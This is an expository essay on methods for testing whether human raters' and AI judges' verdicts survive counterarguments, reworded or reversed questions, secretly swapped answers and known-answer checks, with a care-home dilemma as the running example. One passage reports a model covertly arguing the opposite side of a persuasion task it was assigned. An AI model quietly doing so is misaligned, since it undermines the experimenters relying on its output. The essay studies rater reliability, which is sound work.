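Choosing counterarguments by how many verdicts they change can favor manipulative ones. If the experimenter tries 200 drafts in a case about a daughter and keeps the one that changes the most verdicts, that draft may have succeeded because it says her relatives will blame her at the funeral. People who know the subject should first discard drafts that are inaccurate, irrelevant or manipulative. The experimenter can then test the rest on pilot raters and measure the best draft's effect on new raters, because chance usually inflates the top result in a pilot.

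Both sides should get the same model and the same number of drafts, but the model may still argue one side less well. In an experiment on promoting conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was told to argue for it. A model could similarly write a weak case for keeping the mother at home, and raters who rejected it would look more firmly committed to "move" than they are. Someone who favours keeping her at home should read the case for it and confirm that it is the one they would make.

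Raters who have read misleading arguments also need a correction. In the first of the experiments that promoted conspiracy theories, a second conversation rebutted the model's false claims and lowered belief to 5.8 points below its starting level. Correcting raters before the retest would spoil the measurement, but waiting until afterwards would leave them misinformed for weeks. The experimenter can avoid this problem by using a deliberately bad argument in which every fact is true and only the logic is flawed.

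## Reversing and rewording the question

Unlike a counterargument, which gives raters something new to think about, an experimenter can change how a question is presented without changing anything that bears on the answer. Any good reason for the first verdict then applies equally to the second, so a stable rater has no reason to switch. Four changes of this kind suit the care-home question.

| Change | What a stable rater does | What a failure may expose |
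|---|---|---|
| Swap the left and right answers | Picks the same answer in its new place | A habit of picking one side |
| Ask which answer is *worse* advice | Names the answer they didn't pick as better | Looking for merits under one question and faults under the other |
| Reword the case without changing its meaning | Gives the same verdict | A reaction to particular words, such as "put her in a home" |
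| Change what happens if the daughter does nothing | Gives the same verdict | A preference for whatever is already arranged |

For the last change, half of the raters could read that a care home will admit the mother on Monday unless her daughter cancels, while the other half read that a night carer will start on Monday unless the daughter cancels.

Plain repetition misses these faults. A rater who always picks the left-hand answer, for example, looks perfectly consistent until the experimenter swaps the sides.

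### Left and right, better and worse

Human raters' verdicts seem to change little when the two responses swap places. *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of AI models in ten Indian languages, repeated a random 10% of its comparisons with the responses flipped, and the human verdicts stayed the same over 90% of the time on average. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. This may be because the later response makes a stronger impression, or because stronger models wrote more of the second responses. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) randomized the positions, which rules out the second explanation, and found that people chose the second response almost exactly half the time. Individual raters could still be biased by position, because those who favour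 the first response and those who favour the second would cancel out.

AI judges, which compare responses in place of human raters, do worse. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response over 60% of the time. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tended to favor the first instead. When they compared overall quality, they reached the same verdict in both orders for 70% of pairs, picked whichever response came first for 16%, and picked whichever came second for 5%. Because the direction of the bias varies, no fixed correction works, and the experimenter has to run both orders.

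Researchers can ask one group which answer is better and another which is worse, so nobody has to answer twice. If 60% of the first group call the move answer better, about 40% of the second should call it worse. But the move answer has a striking merit, ending the dangerous nights, and a striking fault, breaking the promise. Raters who look for merits when they read "better" and faults when they read "worse" might pick it under either wording. If 60% call it better and 55% call it worse, the wording of the question has influenced the verdicts. Some raters will overlook the word "worse", but if 10% do, the 40% only rises to 42%.

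In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in ten reward models, which RLHF uses to predict what raters prefer. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones. When the question was worded negatively, they distinguished more finely among negative words.

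A rewording has to preserve the question's meaning, which is hard. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) steered people's preferences between two paths by changing only the question. One version asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and another asked which reflected better decision-making. A reckless path can turn out well, so a person could answer these two questions differently without contradiction. Before using a pair of wordings, the experimenter can ask people outside the study whether the two mean the same thing. Even switching from choosing to scoring may matter, since Ghafouri and colleagues note that people sometimes choose one option and then give the other a higher score.

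### Whether reflection removes the effects of wording and order

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes the best-known wording effect, which comes from an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants chose between two government programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% of people chose the certain programme. When that programme was described as one in which 400 people "will die", 22% chose it.

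In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether careful thinkers escape such effects. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, with 921 people who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Before each answer, they told a random half of the participants to consider arguments for and against their first reaction, variants of the case and other ways of describing it. These participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Their median time on the first case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for the others.

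Participants first judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). One was to flip a switch that diverts the boxcar towards a single person. The other was to push someone into its path or, for half of the participants, to drop someone there with a lever. Participants who judged the switch first gave it an average rating of 3.2, while those who had just judged pushing or dropping gave it 4.2. The share of participants who rated flipping the switch the same as pushing was 24% when the switch came first and 45% when pushing came first.

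They then chose between programmes like Tversky and Kahneman's. Among the philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the options described deaths and 32% when the options described lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

Reflection changed some answers. Of the participants told to reflect, 39% rated the two boxcar cases the same, compared with 54% of the rest. But reflection did not detectably shrink the effects of order or wording, although the experiment was large enough to pick up fairly small differences. Philosophers who knew these puzzles, called themselves experts on them, or reported a stable opinion beforehand were no less affected, though the evidence for this is weaker because these groups were smaller. Depending on the order, 26% or 56% of ethics specialists rated the two boxcar cases the same, compared with 42% or 52% of the other philosophers. The difference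 between the groups could be due to chance. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed the findings. An experimenter therefore can't skip these probes for raters who say they have a settled view.

One objection is that the two wordings differ in meaning. "200 people will be saved" might mean *at least* 200, and "400 people will die" might mean at least 400, in which case switching answers is sensible. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on participants' answers about the second disaster, but their answers about the first one carried over. Experts who know that the numbers are meant to be exact should also have shown a smaller effect.

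A stronger reservation is that participants reflected for only a minute and a half, and nobody showed them their own conflicting answers and asked them to reconcile the two. The experiment shows that telling people to consider other descriptions is not enough, but not whether longer or better-directed thought would be.

### The reversal test

People also tend to favour whatever is already in place. Bostrom and Ord cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with reliable supplies and others with cheaper, less reliable ones. Both groups considered the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the customers with reliable supplies preferred what they had, and fewer than 6% wanted the other group's service. The proportions were almost identical among customers with unreliable supplies.

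A preference for the existing option may be reasonable, because people can grow attached to what they have or plan around it. Bostrom and Ord reserve the term *status quo bias* for cases where someone wrongly judges an option better because it is the existing one. They devised the reversal test to find such cases in debates about enhancing human intelligence.

The test starts with a person who thinks that raising some quantity would have bad consequences overall. The experimenter asks whether lowering it would be bad too. If the person says yes, they are committed to the view that the present level is better than the levels just above and just below it. A quantity that can take many values usually has only a few such levels, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one of them. The burden is then on the person to explain why it is. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord conclude that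 there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord consider four possible reasons to keep a quantity at its current level. Evolution may already have tuned it, as it probably has the size of the heart relative to the body. The burden of making the change may outweigh the benefit, which could justify the United States keeping its old units of measurement. The change may risk a large loss for a small benefit. Or the benefits may go only to people who would not otherwise exist, which on some ethical views gives no reason to create them. Bostrom and Ord argue that none of these justifies the objection to raising intelligence, but they accept that making everyone four inches taller might not be worth redesigning clothes, buildings and vehicles.

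Suppose a rater is judging how often an AI assistant should volunteer criticism. When people send it drafts and ask only for a spelling check, it also points out a weakness in the argument 20% of the time. The rater thinks 30% would be worse because it would discourage people. When asked about 10%, the rater thinks that would also be worse, because people would send out bad drafts. The rater then has to explain why 20% is about right.

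The rater might answer that the developer has already tuned the rate using feedback from users. This parallels the argument from evolution and has the same weakness. Evolution selects for reproduction rather than a good life, and user feedback may select for what pleases people rather than what helps them. Another answer is that regular users have learned to take silence as approval, so any change would mislead them. That is a real drawback, but it lasts only until they adjust. The rater might also say that harsh criticism could make a few vulnerable writers give up altogether. That is a reason not to raise the rate to 30%, but it is equally a reason to lower it to 10%, so on its own it can't justify staying at 20%.

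Bostrom and Ord add a *double reversal test* for people who object to a change because of its costs or risks. They imagine that a chemical in the water supply is about to make everyone less intelligent. A permanent gene therapy would exactly offset the damage, and most people would accept it. Years later the chemical disappears, and intelligence will rise above its old level unless someone poisons the water again. Anyone who would refuse to poison it has accepted the higher level, and Bostrom and Ord argue that this person should have welcomed the therapy even without the chemical.

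Suppose an update would cut the assistant's rate of criticism to 10%, and the developer adds an instruction that restores it to 20%. A later update removes the original problem, so the rate will rise to 30% if the instruction stays. A rater who would leave the instruction in place has accepted 30% after all. A rater who would delete it has been consistent, but this is weaker evidence than in the original story, because deleting a line of text is much less drastic than poisoning a reservoir. The rater may still prefer 20% only because it is familiar.

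An experimenter can also test for this bias without a debate, by telling randomly assigned groups of raters that the current rate is 10%, 20% or 30% and asking which rate would be best. Stable raters give about the same answer whichever rate they are told. If the average answer is 14% in the first group and 26% in the last, the stated rate has pulled their judgments towards it. Raters may reasonably assume that the developer had grounds for the current rate, so the experimenter should tell them that the developer picked it arbitrarily.

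The reversal test applies to a narrow set of questions. It needs a quantity that can go up or down, so it could apply to the number of nights a week that a carer comes, but not to a choice between moving and staying. It works best for small changes, because a wide range is more likely to contain a peak. For example, 0% and 80% could easily both be worse than 20%. The test also covers only consequences. A rater who thinks that honesty requires the assistant to mention every serious flaw is appealing to a duty, and the test provides little evidence about whether that duty exists.

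### Showing raters the answer they rejected

Experiments on *choice blindness*, the failure to notice that someone has replaced one's choice with another, suggest that showing raters their earlier verdict and asking whether they stand by it would reveal little, though it would be quicker. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) describes a paper survey of moral opinions that secretly altered people's answers. Corbyn, in *People Can Be Tricked into Reversing Their Opinions on Morality*, reports that some of the 160 volunteers constructed good arguments for the opposite of what they had first said.

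*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the method to ratings of AI responses. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of short responses and picked the better one. For ten of the pairs, they then saw a new page with a single response, labelled as their choice, and were asked why it was better. On four of these pages, the response was the one they had rejected. Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four.

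One pair of responses answered a question about why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose the response that explained the connection with Venus. The page then displayed the other response, which wrongly states that Lucifer *is* a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised this response for giving "specific and accurate information" and cited the claim about Lucifer's brightness.

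The 91% overstates how many people adopted the rejected response. AI models sorted the justifications by content, and Wu checked the sorting. Only 42 of the 200, or 21%, drew on the displayed response, as in the Lucifer example. Another 69 drew on the response the participant had really chosen, possibly from memory without a close reading of the page. The other 71 that were sorted as vague, such as "Good response. I like it", could not be traced to either response. Nine participants who never objected during the task also described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Paid workers have little reason to stop and report what looks like a glitch.

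An experimenter who sees only that a rater agreed with a displayed verdict can't tell whether it was the rater's own. Suppose a page shows raters their own verdict half the time and the opposite verdict the other half. If they never object to their own and object to 9% of the others, then only 1 / 1.91, or 52%, of the verdicts they accept are theirs. Agreement with a displayed verdict is therefore weak evidence that the rater endorses it. Written reasons add less than one might hope, since people can write reasons for a choice they never made. A retest should show both answers again, without marking the earlier choice, and ask for a new verdict.

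The setting probably made swaps easy to miss. The responses were short, the topics mattered little to the participants, and the page showed only one response, whereas many rating platforms show both. Someone who has nursed a parent might notice at once that the page had reversed their verdict on the care home. Wu also never asked participants to choose again, so the experiment doesn't show that their preferences changed.

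Wu tried something similar on fifteen AI judges by telling each one, matter-of-factly, that it had preferred the other response. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. For some judges, resistance depended on being able to reread their own reasons. When DeepSeek-R1's first answer contained only its choice, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Openly pressing the judges to reconsider was far more effective than misinforming them, and they abandoned a median of 91% of verdicts. In a separate test, Wu had to reverse between a sixth and a third of the training labels to halve the gap between a reward model's scores for preferred and rejected responses. Reversing 10% lowered the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

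### Swaps that change later opinions, and a fairer version

Secretly swapping people's answers can also change the opinions being tested. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) had 140 people in Sweden mark how far they agreed with 12 political proposals. A tablet moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale, and participants then reviewed their answers with an experimenter. They corrected 48% of the altered answers. When they accepted an altered answer, their opinion a week later was on the opposite side from their original answer 41% of the time, compared with 12% for unaltered answers.

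That comparison exaggerates the effect, because participants accepted an altered answer more often when they had been unsure at first. When the altered answers that participants corrected are also counted, about 26% of opinions had switched sides after a week, still 14 percentage points more than for unaltered answers. Soon after the review, the shift was larger among participants who had explained the altered answer aloud than among those who had only confirmed it. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

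Swapping a rater's verdict may affect the rater's later verdicts, so experimenters should do it after all the other probes, or only with raters whose verdicts serve no other purpose. Nobody should use the affected answers to train a model.

The probe also requires lying to people about what they said. Wu explained the deception straight after the task and let participants withdraw their data. Strandberg and colleagues waited until after the retest a week later, then asked for consent to use the data. The delay let them measure lasting effects, but it left people for a week with political opinions that an experimenter had planted. Professional raters have another reason to object, because their pay depends on the platform. Raters who discover one trick may also stop reporting real errors.

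In a fairer version, the consent form would say that some pages contain deliberate mistakes and that an explanation will follow. Raters who have been warned will look harder, so they will probably miss fewer swaps than other raters would. The questions should be less personal than the care-home case, because someone who once made such a promise may be upset to learn that they have just argued for breaking it. At the end of the session, the experimenter should show each swapped pair again with the rater's real choice marked, explain the purpose, and let the rater choose again or withdraw their data without losing pay. A later retest can show whether the swaps still influence the rater's answers after the correction.

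For many purposes, the experimenter can avoid deception by showing raters a real verdict from someone else. The experimenter might truthfully tell raters that another rater preferred the stay answer, give that rater's reason and ask whether they agree. Half of the raters would see a verdict that matches their own, and half would see the opposite. If 90% accept a matching verdict and 70% accept an opposing one, their agreement is weak evidence of their own view. This design measures how informative agreement with a displayed verdict is, but not whether people recognize their own choices.

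## Checking the test on questions with known answers

The probes show whether a rater's verdict changes, but not whether the rater was right to keep or change it. To find out, an experimenter can run the same probes on questions with known answers and compare how often right and wrong verdicts survive. If wrong verdicts survive as often as right ones, survival is no evidence that a verdict is correct.

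Suppose a park holds 140 people, with 100 more adults than children. There are 20 children, but many people think there are 40, which would leave 100 adults, only 60 more than the children. If a rater chooses between 20 and 40, reads an argument for the number they didn't choose, and then chooses again, there are four possible outcomes.

| First answer | Rater keeps it | Rater switches |
|---|---|---|
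| 20 (right) | **Stable and right:** checks that 120 and 20 make 140, and differ by 100 | **Unstable and right:** reads that 140 minus 100 is 40, and gives in |
| 40 (wrong) | **Stable and wrong:** trusts the subtraction and ignores the word "more" | **Unstable and wrong:** notices that 100 is only 60 more than 40 |

On the care-home question, the experimenter can see whether a rater's judgment changed but not whether it was correct. Questions with known answers let the experimenter measure how the two are related.

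### What a pass or a failure is worth

In an invented example, raters give 1,000 verdicts on questions with known answers, and 700 are right. After a counterargument, the raters keep 90% of their right verdicts and 60% of their wrong ones. The 810 verdicts they keep include 630 right ones, so a verdict that passes the test has about a 78% chance of being right, up from 70%. Of the 190 that fail, only 70 are right, or about 37%.

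A failure therefore lowers the estimate by 33 percentage points, while a pass raises it by only 8. A pass changes the estimate less because most wrong verdicts also pass this probe. Right verdicts are 1.5 times as likely to pass as wrong ones (90% against 60%), whereas wrong verdicts are four times as likely to fail as right ones (40% against 10%).

A harsher probe reverses this. If only 40% of right verdicts and 10% of wrong ones survive, a pass raises the 70% to about 90%, while a failure lowers it only to about 61%. A pass shifts the odds more than a failure does whenever the two survival rates add up to less than 100%. So an experimenter who wants good evidence *for* a verdict needs a probe that few wrong verdicts survive, even if it also overturns many right ones.

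### How often wrong answers survive

When people get more time to think, wrong answers may survive almost as often as right ones. Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Adieu Bias*, gave French speakers problems like the one about the park. Participants first had between three and eight seconds to answer while remembering a pattern of dots, then as long as they liked to answer again. In the first block, the control group of 77 people got 32.8% of answers right initially and 42.8% right after further thought. They got 51.1% wrong both times. These averages imply that about 81% of right answers stayed right and about 76% of wrong ones stayed wrong. Knowing that someone had stuck with an answer would raise its chance of being right only from 33% to 34%.

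The problems were designed to lead people into a particular mistake, so other questions may give better results. Some problems also had four options, and a switch from one wrong answer to another counts as survival here. But participants were capable of avoiding the errors. When a second group received short explanations of similar problems, its share of correct first answers rose from 37.8% to 82.8%. A relevant explanation therefore exposed these errors much better than extra time did.

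New evidence can help too. In *Motor precision shapes information seeking in perceptual decisions*, participants could ask to look again at what they were judging. After a second look, they changed 57% of their wrong answers and 16% of their right ones. Since 61% of the first answers had been right, about 75% of the first answers they kept were right, compared with about 31% of those they changed.

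People fail to correct some errors even when they know they have made them. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, participants averaged 2.7 right answers out of 8 on problems with a tempting wrong answer. The researchers then told them which answers were wrong and let them try again, but the average rose only to 3.9. A rater who doesn't know how to solve a problem can keep a wrong answer no matter how many times they reconsider it.

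Counting corrections and new mistakes is not enough to compare survival rates. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) prompted AI models to reconsider their answers to maths problems, and 50,574 answers went from wrong to right while 23,500 went from right to wrong. It looks as if wrong answers were far less stable. But the models had begun with only 32.2% right, so there were about twice as many wrong answers to correct. About 77% of right answers stayed right, and about 77% of wrong answers stayed wrong. (Some of the latter may have changed to a different wrong answer, which these counts don't show.)

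The link between changing an answer and having been wrong is stronger in medical students' exam answers. Ouyang, Harik and colleagues (2019), in *Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination*, analysed 27,830 people taking a US licensing exam. In a one-hour block, examinees returned to an average of 16 questions each and kept 91% of those answers. About 29% of the answers they replaced had been right.

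But those examinees chose which answers to reconsider. *Apples to Oranges* (2018) estimates that people who change exam answers benefit, while people who keep theirs would have lost marks by changing. Examinees may change an answer because they have noticed a mistake. A probe that asks everyone to reconsider everything also produces changes from people who haven't noticed one, so a change made under the probe is probably weaker evidence of error than a voluntary change.

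On some questions, wrong answers may survive more often than right ones. *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* (Koriat, Undorf and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments in which people were more confident in wrong answers than in right ones on questions that most people get wrong. Confidence in a first answer also predicted whether people would repeat it. If right answers survived 60% of the time and wrong ones 90%, an answer with a 70% chance of being right would have only about a 61% chance after passing the test. The known-answer questions should therefore include some that mislead most people, and the experimenter should report their survival rates separately.

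### Research that starts from an AI model's answer

When raters think further about a question, they often start from an answer that someone else has proposed. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether online research helps people catch an AI model's errors. They recruited 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. One question was to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed by a single word.

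Participants first stated how likely each option was to be right. They then read an answer with reasons from GPT-4, an AI model that was right on 75% of the questions, and revised their probabilities. The instructions said the model was usually but not always right. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave their final probabilities. A random half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by the same model, to help them check its answer.

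On average, participants roughly tripled the odds they gave to the right option between their first and final answers. But they became more confident in the model's answer when they read it, and again after the research, even when the model was wrong, though they moved less towards its wrong answers than towards its right ones. Their final accuracy was 74% without the list of questions and 73% with it, no better than the model alone.

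The participants' comments suggest how research can strengthen a mistaken belief. One participant who became more confident in a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". A wrong legal answer may quote a real rule and define it properly but overlook an exception. Someone who checks the quotation and the definition will find both accurate. This feels like support for the conclusion, even though both would be accurate whether the conclusion was right or wrong. The person doesn't find the exception because the answer gave them no reason to look for it.

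A weak search that finds no mistake is poor evidence that an answer is right, just as surviving a badly written counterargument is poor evidence that a judgment is sound. Suppose a rater correctly gives the model's answer a 75% chance of being right. If a search exposes only 10% of wrong answers and never flags a right one, finding nothing should raise that chance to just 77%. Participants' searches in the study by Recchia and colleagues may also have been weak. For the questions that the model got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the research questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

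The experiment doesn't prove that seeing the model's answer caused the problem, because no group was randomly assigned to do the research without seeing it. The wrong options might have attracted people anyway. The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports that a separate group of ten people who used only web search also averaged 73%. Two of them beat all 106 participants in the main experiment, but two others did worse than nearly all of them, so a group this small provides little evidence. Participants in the second wave of the experiment still became more confident in the model's errors, even though they earned $15 for each right answer.

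Thinking longer can improve people's own initial answers. In *Deliberation in Guesstimation*, participants estimated quantities by gut feeling and then thought further, which improved 62.9% of the estimates. This was a different kind of task from Recchia and colleagues', so the contrast with their results is only suggestive.

Showing people both sides may reduce the pull of the first answer. In an earlier experiment described in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people each discussed four questions with an AI model. Some first read the model's arguments for both options. Someone who began with 50% confidence in the model's preferred answer would have moved to about 75% after reading both arguments, compared with about 83% without them. Those who read both were also more accurate on questions the model got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison and found no clear improvement in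 accuracy overall.

A rater's own first verdict can similarly influence the final one. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) warns that people who answer twice may be reluctant to abandon their first answer, and suggests a control group that answers only once, after deliberating. Suppose 70% of that group gets a known-answer item right, compared with 60% of raters whose final answer followed a quick first one. The gap suggests that committing to an early answer kept some raters from correcting it. Comparing the same two groups on the care-home question would show whether an early verdict affects the final one, but not which final verdict is better.

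### What a failed check justifies

Economists face a similar problem when they want to know whether people's choices serve their own aims. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) call a person's choice improvable if someone who had the same information, fully knew that person's aims and reasoned perfectly would choose differently. This is close to saying that the choice differs from the person's idealized judgment. The researchers compared three ways of finding such choices, in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions.

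In a typical decision, participants chose between a sure sum and a bag of tickets, some worth $30 and the rest worth nothing. The sure sum was $1 more than the bag's average payout in half of the decisions and $1 less in the other half. A person who cared only about the average payout would take the sure sum half the time, but participants took it about three-quarters of the time. The three methods led to different explanations of this caution.

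| Method | Result | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether people understand the options | Those who described the tickets correctly took the sure sum 75% of the time, and the others 67% | Misunderstanding doesn't explain the caution |
| Ask how confident they are | They took the sure sum in 43% of low-confidence choices and 78% of the others | A *lack* of caution is the mistake |
| See whether the pattern also appears where it is clearly an error | They took the "safe" option 64% of the time in similar tasks without risk, where 50% was right | The caution is the mistake |

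The last two diagnoses can't both be right about the caution itself, unless the methods detect different kinds of error. An experimenter who used only one method could have reached a confident conclusion without learning that another method supported the opposite one.

Bernheim and colleagues allow an analyst to exclude a choice that fails such a check from the evidence about what the person wants. Passing shows only that the choice doesn't have the particular defect the check looks for. A check that misses many errors can still be useful, because other checks may catch them, and it does less harm than a check that rejects many good choices.

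The tasks without risk have known right answers, so they can be used to test the check of understanding. Participants who described the options correctly chose the better one 97% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made mistakes. The check missed about a quarter of the wrong choices and flagged about 17% of the right ones. Bernheim and colleagues would exclude even the right choices that failed the check, because a person who has misread the options is right only by luck.

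If a counterargument overturns the original "move" verdict, the experimenter can likewise drop that verdict from a set of training data, but the reversal alone doesn't justify relabelling it as "stay". If 95% of first verdicts are right, and we use the invented survival rates of 90% for right verdicts and 60% for wrong ones, about 83% of the overturned verdicts would have been right, so replacing them with their opposites would mostly add errors.

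Low confidence is a poor reason to exclude a verdict, because people are often unsure for reasons that don't imply a mistake. Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 people to rate eight reasons for their doubts about particular choices. For the risky choices, a reason that implied a possible mistake, such as having misunderstood the options or used a careless shortcut, got the top rating 22% of the time. A reason that implied no mistake got it 87% of the time (the figures total more than 100% because of ties). The most common of these was that the chosen option might turn out badly. Others were that the options seemed almost equally good, or that there was more than one reasonable way to weigh them.

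A rater who is 60% confident in the answer "move" may likewise mean that care homes vary and this one could turn out badly. The rater can doubt the outcome and still firmly believe that moving is the better advice. Confidence ratings still help predict which verdicts will change when raters are asked again. But to treat low confidence as a sign of error, the experimenter would need to ask raters why they are unsure, and some raters will misunderstand that question too.

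### Whether survival rates carry over

Suppose wrong verdicts on legal questions survive a counterargument 60% of the time. An experimenter who applies that figure to the care-home question has to assume that wrong verdicts there would survive at a similar rate. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because that would require knowing which verdicts on the care-home question are wrong.

Bernheim and colleagues' third method also involves drawing conclusions about one kind of question from errors on another, and their criticism of it applies here. In their tasks without risk, every ticket in a bag was worth the same, so participants only had to work out which bag paid more. Many chose the "safe" option too often, as they had in the risky tasks, but this does not prove that the same faulty reasoning caused both errors.

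Some participants had mistaken the tasks without risk for risky ones. When a version of these tasks prominently reminded participants that there was no risk, they chose the "safe" option 56% of the time, down from 64%. They remained as cautious as before in the risky tasks. The pattern was also much stronger among people whose descriptions showed that they had misread the tasks. Playing safe because you mistake a riskless task for a gamble is an error, but this doesn't show that playing safe in a real gamble is a mistake.

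The economist Oprea, whose earlier experiments had used the same method, replies that people who misread instructions are inattentive and take the same shortcuts everywhere. Bernheim and colleagues answer that, if so, attentive people should also have been less cautious in the risky tasks. In their data, attentive people were slightly *more* cautious in those tasks, though Oprea had found some evidence of the opposite.

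Bernheim and colleagues suggest asking what causes the errors on the checkable task, whether the same cause operates on the other task, and whether its effect would be an error there too. Careless reading carries over, since a rater who overlooks an exception in a legal question may also overlook the door alarm in the stay answer, and both are mistakes. Deference to a confident AI model might carry over too. But raters abandon many wrong legal verdicts because the counterargument cites a rule that settles the matter. No such rule settles how much the daughter's promise should count, so wrong verdicts on the care-home question may survive more often than wrong legal ones.

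Correct verdicts may also be less stable on moral questions than on legal ones. A rater who gives the right weight to a promise has no equivalent of the statute that supports a correct legal answer, and so may yield to a well-written objection.

Results differ even among questions with known answers. The prompt that led AI models to correct twice as many maths answers as they spoiled had almost no net effect on crosswords, where 5,380 answers improved and 5,004 got worse. People's judgments also vary between questions within a single task. In *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments*, Koriat and Yehudai (2026) examined how sure people were that they would recognize answers they could not recall. On average, the surer people were, the more others agreed with them, but the correlation ranged from −0.41 to 0.90 across questions. When the researchers split the participants into two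 groups, many of the same questions stood out in both, so the variation was not just noise.

An experimenter can at least test the assumption across subjects where the answers can be checked. With questions like Recchia and colleagues', the experimenter could measure survival rates on law and surgery, use them to predict how many of the surviving Lojban answers are right, and then check the prediction. If the prediction fails, there is little reason to trust the same rates on the care-home question. Success would be encouraging, but the rates might still not carry over to the care-home question, because law, surgery and Lojban all have facts that a rater can look up.

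Known-answer items are also more useful when they resemble parts of the uncheckable question. Raters could judge how quickly dementia usually progresses, how often night carers fail to turn up, or who may legally decide for the mother. Experts can check those answers, so survival rates on them are a reasonable guide to how well the probe exposes factual mistakes in the care-home verdict, but a much weaker guide to how well it tests judgments about the weight of the promise.

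For that part of the question, the experimenter can report results for a range of assumptions. For example, the experimenter might start out 70% confident that a verdict is right and assume that right verdicts survive 90% of the time. A pass then raises that confidence to 78% if wrong verdicts survive 60% of the time, but only to 72% if they survive 80% of the time. If wrong verdicts also survive 90% of the time, neither a pass nor a failure changes the experimenter's confidence.

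## What stability shows when no answer can be checked

To estimate how often wrong verdicts survive, we have to assume that a verdict on the care-home question can be wrong. Philosophers disagree about what would make a verdict wrong, and what a stable verdict shows depends on who is right.

On the independent-fact view, one answer is better advice whatever anyone thinks of it, even after a lifetime of reflection. A stable verdict is evidence of that fact, but it can still be wrong, just as a thermometer can give a steady but wrong reading. On the endorsement view (which philosophers call idealizing subjectivism), there is no separate fact for the verdict to match. The move answer is correct for a rater *because* the rater would endorse it after ideal reflection. If every carer would choose "move" after perfect reflection, someone who holds the independent-fact view can agree that the answer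 is correct, but would say that reflection led the carers to the truth rather than made it true.

A stability test can't decide between the independent-fact view and the endorsement view, since both imply that good verdicts will tend to survive it. The views differ on whether people could reflect perfectly, all agree and still be wrong. This is possible on the independent-fact view but not on the endorsement view, which defines a mistaken verdict as one that ideal reflection would change.

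On the endorsement view, a stability test gives only partial evidence of correctness, because it covers a few steps of a very long process of reflection. Suppose full reflection on the care home involves 200 considerations, and any one of four would permanently overturn a rater's "move" verdict. A test that presents five of the 200 at random will miss all four about 90% of the time, and the wrong verdict will pass. A failure can also mislead, if the argument that changed the rater's mind has a good reply that the rater never considered.

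In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that if truths in some area depend on people's attitudes, AI systems should find them easier to discover, because what people would care about in hypothetical circumstances is verifiable. That may be so in principle, but no experimenter can observe the judgment a person would reach after ideal reflection. Stability is therefore fallible evidence whether or not those truths depend on attitudes.

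### Which improvements to allow

The endorsement view needs a rule for which changes to a rater count as improvements. Presumably, giving the rater more facts counts and hypnosis doesn't. But an experimenter who allows whatever leads raters to the right verdict has already assumed what the right verdict is. Raters could say which changes they trust, but they may be unsure or trust the wrong ones. Asking what they would trust after idealization is circular, because the experimenter would first need to know which changes idealize them. It also excludes very little, since a hypnotist could convince people that hypnosis had improved their judgment.

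If a test had this problem, its verdicts would depend on which improvements the experimenter chose. Suppose one group of raters studies statistics about dementia, another spends an afternoon in a care home, and a third thinks alone for an hour after a good night's sleep. If 64%, 66% and 65% then choose "move", the choice of improvement hardly matters. If the figures are 64%, 41% and 70%, the experimenter has to explain whether the afternoon in the care home removed ignorance or created a bias, and can't tell which from the percentages.

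*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) defends idealization against a related objection from the philosopher David Enoch. Enoch argues that it makes sense to clean a watch or charge its battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, any reading would be right, and there would be nothing to improve. Similarly, if people's desires make things good for them, it is hard to see why informed desires should count for more than the desires they actually have. Enoch suspects that the only good reasons for idealizing assume that there is a fact about what is good for people that doesn't depend on their desires.

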